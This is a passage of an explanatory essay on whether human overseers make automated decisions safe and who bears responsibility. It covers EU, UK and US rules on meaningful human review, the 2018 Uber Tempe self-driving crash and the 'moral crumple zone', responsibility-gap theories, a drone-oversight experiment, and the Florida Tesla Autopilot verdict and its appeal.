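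The word "solely" lets companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

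A German credit case closed another loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a private agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA what it knew about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

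In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would lose much of their protection, because SCHUFA would not be responsible for any decision and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

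Under the ruling, how the law applies depends on what people do with a score and not only on who signs the decision letter. The ruling could also apply to job applicants if a separate company scores them and employers nearly always follow the score. It changes less when the employer runs the tool itself and the software company only processes data on its behalf, because the employer is then responsible under Article 22 anyway. The court also did not define "strongly". A bank that rejects 99 percent of people with poor scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but one that rejects 70 percent might not, and a high percentage could also mean that the scores are accurate.

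The parcel company's 1,800 hidden applicants are a much easier case, since no human looked at them. The company might still be allowed to use the filter. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting to hire anyone. The company would find this harder to argue with 3,000 applications, and even if it succeeded, a rejected applicant could insist that a person look at their CV.

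### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK's definition is a little clearer than the EU's, but its rules are less strict. Companies can generally make significant decisions by software alone as long as they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

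California's privacy regulator has a more precise test for human involvement, and businesses must comply with it from 1 January 2027. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

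Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. The state delayed the law's start until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences an important decision, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person make the final choice.

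| Law | When a human's role is sufficient | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence considers all the relevant data | Without such a person, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK: 2025 Act | The involvement is "meaningful", taking account of profiling | Without it, the company must inform people, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention |
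| California: privacy rules | The person understands the output, reviews it with other information and can change the decision | Without it, the business must give notice and explanations and, with some exceptions, let people opt out |
| Colorado: 2026 law | A human's role does not in itself exempt the tool | People must receive notice, and after an adverse decision can correct their data and ask for human review |

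Doctors who signed denials in batches, as Cigna's did, would fail the EU, UK and California tests because they never opened the patients' files. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment would probably pass all three, because they understood the recommendation, listened to the recording themselves and could reject the AI's answer. But they still missed many of the AI's errors, so passing these tests doesn't show that a conscientious reviewer improves decisions.

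They also give companies a reason to keep a person in the process just to avoid other requirements. Under California's rules, a business with a sufficiently involved human doesn't need to offer applicants an opt-out, and hiring a reviewer may be cheaper than building the opt-out. That is acceptable if the reviewer does a good job. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive, because adding a human doesn't stop a hiring tool from being classified as high-risk.

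### Do oversight rules make bad tools respectable?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that many such rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed or controversial tools without fixing them. An agency can buy a tool it has doubts about because an official is supposed to catch the mistakes. When the official fails to catch them, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

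A Wisconsin case shows how the promise of human judgement can make a questionable tool acceptable. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula was secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the score, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. The warnings were better than none, but judges still had to correct for the weaknesses of a formula that neither they nor the defendant could inspect.

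Green's first criticism is too sweeping to apply to all human oversight. Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial worked well with AI, and human review probably prevented some wrongful fraud findings in Michigan. But it is a much stronger criticism of what legislators knew. The policies he studied generally assumed that oversight would work, and experiments on hiring, medicine and coding agents have since shown that it often fails.

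Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. Robodebt would have had trouble getting through this process, because the government already had legal advice against income averaging.

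His proposal has drawbacks. Good evidence about oversight takes months to collect and may not apply in another office. Useful tools would be delayed, and in the meantime officials would make decisions without them, although unaided officials also make mistakes and discriminate. Agencies might also pay for weak studies that reach the conclusions they want. It would make sense to demand more evidence for a tool that can take away someone's benefits than for one that sorts incoming mail.

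Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to manage risks, check its data, meet accuracy requirements and design for oversight. Providers and deployers can both face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, while the Act sets no comparable penalty for the individual recruiter. Public bodies, and some private deployers such as banks that score credit, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how human oversight will work. This assessment is quite close to the justification Green wants, though it involves no public vote and most private employers don't have to do it. Other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive, determine who must compensate a victim.

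This reply answers the charge that oversight rules free designers of responsibility, at least once the Act applies. It is less convincing on evidence that oversight works, because Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible but does not explicitly require anyone to show that real overseers catch errors. According to AESIA's guide, European standards bodies were working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight in December 2025. They could close this gap by including a test of overseers' performance.

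Such a test would not be difficult for the hiring tool. The software company could give 30 recruiters 200 CVs each with the tool's scores, including 20 from well-qualified people whom the tool underrates because they studied abroad, and count how many of the 20 the recruiters choose to interview. It could compare them with recruiters who see the same CVs without scores. If the recruiters with scores picked four of the 20 and the others picked 14, the software company would know before the parcel company rejected anyone that "the recruiter can always override the score" was not an adequate safeguard.

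## Why is the overseer blamed, and do designers share the responsibility?

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars in Arizona, which did not require companies to apply for permission or explain how they would keep a backup driver alert. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee behind the wheel, later pleaded guilty to a crime. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had designed both the software and the backup driver's job of monitoring it.

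### What the software did

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then changed the label several more times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's drivers routinely met people who did.

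The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second so that a false detection wouldn't make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the driver time to take over, but the alarm didn't sound until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision altogether, and by then it was too late for that, so the software planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that full braking from the start of the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, allowing a third of a second for the brakes to take hold.

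In a decision separate from the one-second delay, Uber had its system switch off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Both companies expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way of ranking conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain supported it.

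### What the driver did

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who took the notes on a simpler tablet. The change let Uber run more cars.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. On her last trip, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

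Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no touches at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If that is true, she still wasn't watching the road, but it would matter whether Uber expected her to read messages while the car was moving.

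### One guilty plea

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. An NTSB finding of probable cause does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of the agency's reports in lawsuits for damages.

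Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone reported a problem.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because Maricopa had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019 Yavapai's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019) and returned the case to Maricopa to decide on any other charges. The NTSB adopted its findings about the company eight months later.

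Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Vasquez's lawyer said, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," and argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee.

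When prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, they were judging whether it had committed a crime, not whether anyone at the company was morally responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human in such a system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology at the person's expense.

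An overseer who is blamed may really have made a mistake. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. But the control room gave them misleading information about the cooling water, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning error by the operators, not by the people who designed the control room.

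Technical standards can also shift blame onto the operator. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. In Tempe, Uber's software held back the brakes as its designers intended, which makes it easy to blame only Vasquez.

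Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public almost two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Within days of the Tempe crash, by contrast, people had seen video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB's preliminary report on the software came two months later.

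Elish also wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear what Vasquez had been looking at. We now know she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Streetlights lit the road, the brakes worked, and she would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been looking. She therefore had the power to prevent the harm and access to the information she needed, which are two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer.

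It is harder to say how much self-control Vasquez had. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, argues that the agency contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that she caused the crash. But behaviour can be both typical and blameworthy, as speeding is. A driver can't always stop her mind from wandering on a route she has completed 73 times, but she can choose not to stream a television show.

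Vasquez therefore deserves some of the blame, so the idea of a moral crumple zone fits her only partly. It fits because she was the one prosecuted, although Uber had removed several safeguards that could have saved Herzberg. If the driver had left her phone at home and kept her eyes on the road, but lost concentration for five seconds, Herzberg would still have died, and a prosecutor could still have said that the driver had one job. Uber's designers would have made the same decisions in both cases, so Vasquez's phone use doesn't reduce their responsibility.

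### The argument that designers are responsible

The argument has four premises:

1. The designers knew, or should have known, that overseers would sometimes stop paying attention and that someone could get hurt.
2. They could have greatly reduced this danger at a reasonable cost.
3. They chose not to.
4. People who could reduce a serious danger to others at a reasonable cost, and who know or should know about it, share the responsibility for the harm if they leave it in place.

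If all four premises are true, the designers share the responsibility. The last is a moral principle that most people accept in other settings. Suppose a hospital pharmacist stores two drugs side by side in almost identical bottles. If a tired nurse picks up the wrong one, the pharmacist is partly responsible, even if the nurse should have read the label.

Uber had good reason to expect its drivers to be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had broken its rule against using phones, even though it rarely checked the videos. It fired nine of them and retrained the others. A poster in the garage Vasquez set out from showed a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*. Psychologists had known about the problem for decades. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk of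 complacency. That suggests carelessness more than a deliberate gamble, but a company that is careless about such a well-known danger is still at fault.

Uber's actions after the crash show that it could have reduced the danger. Within nine months it had put a second person back in each car, limited driving to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and removed the one-second delay.

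Some of these changes might have been harder to make before the crash, when Uber's maximum test speed was 45 mph, because needless hard braking is more dangerous at higher speeds. Uber cut the maximum to 25 mph after the crash. Its worry about false alarms was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents. But neither point excuses removing the second person, whom Uber had been paying for until about five months before Herzberg died.

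Uber clearly chose to have only one person in each car, but the same people may not have made all the relevant choices. An engineer who wrote the braking rule when two people were watching the road had better reason to rely on human oversight than a manager who later removed one of them.

Under this argument, designers are not always to blame when their overseers fail. Anthropic, for example, found that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands it planted in its coding agent, and it has made an automated check the default for many users. If an overseer misses a dangerous command now, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic knew about the problem and did nothing.

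### Does the overseer's choice let the designers off?

Defenders of designers can object that responsibility stops with the last person who freely did something wrong. When someone is stabbed with a kitchen knife, we don't normally blame the shop that sold it. Uber had trained Vasquez for at least three weeks and told her not to use her phone, and nobody forced her to break the rule.

But Uber, unlike the knife shop, relied on its drivers to keep a dangerous machine under control, because it had designed the car to leave emergencies to them. Guarding against a driver's lapse was part of Uber's job, so the lapse doesn't clear Uber of responsibility for what followed.

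People can choose freely and still be predictable as a group. Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe. Suppose 250 drivers each have a 1 percent chance of looking away for a dangerously long time during a shift. Each of them may be free to keep watching, but there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will look away. The company can't tell which driver it will be, but it can design the car and the job to allow for such a lapse.

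The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The objection would be much stronger if Uber had checked its videos every week and she had hidden her phone from the camera.

### Can anyone be responsible for what a learning system does?

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes a problem that arises regardless of the overseer's conduct. We usually hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. But the makers and users of a machine that learns from experience may be unable to predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

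This doesn't help Uber much. Even if nobody could have predicted that the software would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, people at Uber had decided that it should discard her earlier positions when the label changed, and that it should wait a second before braking hard. They didn't need to foresee that particular mistake to know that an experimental system would make some. The less predictable a system is, the more reason its designers have to add safeguards that work whatever goes wrong, such as a second person monitoring it.

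Matthias's worry is more convincing when a product causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of, despite sensible testing and safeguards. Blaming the designers would then be unfair, but someone may still have to explain what happened, compensate the victim or prevent it from happening again, because these duties don't depend on blame.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is at least four different problems. The table applies them to Tempe.

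| Gap | Who is missing | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Vasquez deserves some, and so do those who removed safeguards without good reason, so this gap is small |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to the people affected | An engineer could explain the one-second delay to Herzberg's family, but perhaps not why the software took her for a vehicle |
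| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | Arizona's officials had not required a safety plan from Uber, so they had little to explain their trust with |
| Active responsibility | Someone who treats preventing harm as their job | Uber had no dedicated safety manager |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that machine learning is only one cause of these gaps, and that organisations and laws can also create them, even when the software does not learn. A tool that explained why the car misclassified Herzberg might help close the gap in moral accountability, but it would not fix Uber's lack of a safety manager. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would instead design the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, which requires meeting the conditions of tracking and tracing.

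### Many people each did a little

When many people contribute to a product, it is also hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). According to Elish, Nissenbaum's examples include the Therac-25, where the number of programmers, executives and others involved obscured the part key individuals played.

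The decisions that led to Herzberg's death also involved different kinds of work, including switching off Volvo's automatic braking, programming the one-second delay, combining two jobs into one and leaving the drivers' videos unwatched. Anyone involved in one of these could have assumed the other safeguards would be enough. The NTSB noted that the danger of removing one safeguard depends on which others remain, so a decision that was reasonable in 2016 could have become reckless by 2018 without anyone revisiting it.

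This makes it hard to find the people responsible, but it doesn't mean each of them is only slightly responsible. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and both carry on talking, neither can claim to be only half to blame because the other was there. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that a person's responsibility does not shrink merely because others share it. If it did, a company could make everyone almost blameless for a reckless decision by involving more people in it.

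Vasquez deserves the same amount of blame however much other people deserve, whereas a court can divide a fixed sum of compensation between several parties. How much blame each person deserves depends on what they knew, what they could have changed and how good their reasons were. A manager who removed the second driver to get more cars on the road, knowing that drivers had been using their phones, would deserve a lot. A programmer who wrote the rule for discarding an object's earlier positions, and who had no say over staffing, would deserve much less.

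Sometimes each person may have made only a small, understandable mistake, and the mistakes together may have been fatal. No individual then deserves severe blame. The company may still be at fault for letting so many people work on a dangerous product without assigning anyone to look at the whole product.

### She accepted the job

The prosecutor's remark about "one job" suggests a simpler defence of Uber, that Vasquez agreed to be the safeguard. She accepted the pay, her training covered the software's limits, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor in the crash. Taking the role gave her a duty to watch the road that a passenger would not have had.

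Accepting a job makes someone responsible for doing it, but only as far as a person can. Vasquez could promise not to use her phone, but nobody can promise perfect attention for hours while a car drives itself, and a company that needs that has designed a job people can't do. Uber also changed the job after she took it, since it required two people in each car when she began her training and switched her to working alone in October 2017.

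Vasquez's agreement also can't cancel Uber's duty not to endanger other people on the road. Herzberg had not agreed that one employee's attention could replace the car's emergency brakes. Hiring Vasquez was one way of trying to fulfil that duty, but a company that gives someone a safety task still has to make sure the arrangement works. Similarly, a user who agrees in a chatbot's terms of use to check its answers may be responsible for a careless mistake, but the agreement doesn't bind a stranger whom the mistake harms.

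### Feeling responsible for a crash

Designers can also affect how responsible overseers feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people, recruited online, who oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Each flight worked as follows:

1. After 30 seconds of video, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather.
2. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.
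3. The participant had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

On the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less about the situation and done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions.

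The table gives the test statistic *H*, which is larger when the groups' answers differ more. Dividing *H* by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in the ranked answers explained by the number of actions.

| What participants rated | *H* | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Their part in causing the crash | 58.58 | 21% |
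| Their knowledge of the situation | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the number of actions did not affect how people judged the AI, but the results show a small difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. So when the AI took away their choice, people felt less responsible but did not hold its developer more responsible.

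These feelings are a poor guide to who was responsible. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, so none of the participants was morally responsible for the crash by Sterz and colleagues' definition, which requires the power to make a difference. Yet participants with several useless buttons felt more responsible than those with one.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. The last flight suggests that if a company added buttons that make no difference, its overseers might still blame themselves when something went wrong.

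The group with one action also made better and faster decisions than the others. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Of the restrictions tested in this experiment, only the one that limited the human to approving or rejecting the AI's choice made the drone safer. Participants rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and if an AI is really that reliable, it is fair to ask why the human is there.

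The participants were not professional overseers, and nobody got hurt when the drone crashed. Someone who faced prosecution, as Vasquez did, might feel very differently. But feelings of responsibility can also mislead people who do have power over a system. A manager at Uber's self-driving headquarters in Pittsburgh could have helped remove the second person from cars in Tempe without seeing the road where Herzberg died. That manager might feel no responsibility but would still have to explain why one person was enough.

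## When must the maker pay for harm an overseer failed to prevent?

Prosecutors did not charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but the company settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks. A company can owe a victim money without having committed a crime, even if an overseer made the last mistake. How much it owes depends on the country, the kind of harm and sometimes whether the victim was also the overseer.

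Courts rely on four main ideas. A person or company is negligent if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for harm its defective product causes, however careful the maker was. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, and therefore in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Shared fault means a court divides the blame, usually by percentage, among everyone who contributed to the harm.

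Britain originally adopted strict liability, which may seem harsh on a careful company, for two reasons, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). Manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through insurance and prices, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong inside a factory.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon,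 who was standing beside the Tahoe with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and seriously injured him.

McGee was a very poor overseer. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator to go faster. The car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that he admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds before he reached it. He also accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign.

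The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash with only a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see while reaching for the floor.

McGee testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The judge, Beth Bloom, saw no contradiction between this and his admission that he was responsible for the car. He might have considered himself the captain while expecting his copilot to step in if he made a mistake.

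### What was wrong with Autopilot?

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They had two main theories about what was wrong with the design, and neither required the car to be able to drive itself.

The first was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. McGee was on a two-lane country road with junctions and pedestrians, but he could still switch it on. Tesla could have used geofencing, software that checks the car's location and blocks a feature outside approved areas. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked this way. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended such limits to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

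The second theory was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car monitored attention by detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his access. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, suggested locking drivers out for a week after three forced disengagements.

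The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm once it detected the Tahoe. Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at night in similar conditions. This is a good reply to the argument about braking, but not to the arguments that the car should have disabled self-steering on that road or locked McGee out after his third strikeout, because neither measure required better brakes.

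Florida has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A maker can foresee that some drivers will ignore warnings, especially a driver who has already ignored them 23 times.

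The plaintiffs had more difficulty showing that the defects caused the crash. Their experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. In June 2025 Bloom ruled that an injury can have several causes, so the plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but did not have to eliminate this possibility. Fortune (2025) reported that she threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. The claims about design and inadequate warnings went to trial.

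### How $129 million became $43 million

In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and put the harm at $129 million. Under Florida law, each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault, and McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

| | Total harm | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
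| Both | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla alone owes these, so its total came to about $243 million.

If McGee had been the one injured, his 67 percent share of the blame might have left him with nothing. In most US states, people who bear more than half of the blame for their own injury can't recover any damages, and Florida adopted this rule for most such cases in 2023. California reduces people's awards in proportion to their blame but has no cut-off, so McGee could get $3.3 million there for an injury worth $10 million.

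The cut-off matters because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. For the same weak monitoring, a carmaker can owe $43 million in compensation if a bystander dies and nothing if the inattentive driver does. A badly designed system is most likely to hurt its overseers, who in many states are also the least able to get compensation from its designer.

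### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She ruled that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In an earlier motion to the trial court, Tesla (2025) argued that its car met or exceeded industry standards, that it had warned drivers repeatedly, and that no carmaker can design for someone who overrides the safety features. It also objected that jurors had heard irrelevant evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and its handling of crash data. Two days before the crash, Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee did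 not recall Musk's statements influencing his purchase, so they are better evidence of what drivers in general might believe than of what McGee believed.

The complaint about crash data now looks weaker. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after a researcher recovered data the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

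In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026).

Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in a case about another fatal Autopilot crash (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla wants it applied to its own $42.57 million share, which allows about $128 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support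 Tesla on this point. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes.

| Possible result | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole verdict | $242.6 million |
| It caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| It limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| It removes them | $42.6 million |
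| It finds that Tesla is not liable | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation, which Tesla considers excessive.

### Does liability discourage useful products?

Tesla and its supporters say the verdict will make roads more dangerous. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such liability an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance, and that juries judge a 2019 car by what has since become normal. Extra safety features can also do harm. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it.

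Liability can lead a company to withdraw a product that saves lives. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 100 serious crashes and contributes to ten that would not otherwise have happened. The victims of those ten can sue the company, but nobody pays it for the 100 crashes it prevented. If the damages exceed its profits, the company may withdraw the system.

But the plaintiffs in Florida could win without persuading the jury that Tesla should never have sold Autopilot. Tesla could have restricted it to suitable roads and locked out inattentive drivers while keeping most of its benefits. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). These lawyers earn money from such cases, and the Chamber's members would save money without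 them, but the lawyers' argument is sound within limits.

Too little liability also distorts a company's decisions. If a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million of harm to bystanders, a company that had to pay for all the harm would add it, but one that paid for only 33 percent would save $17 million by leaving it out. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but if juries set them unpredictably, companies may become too cautious.

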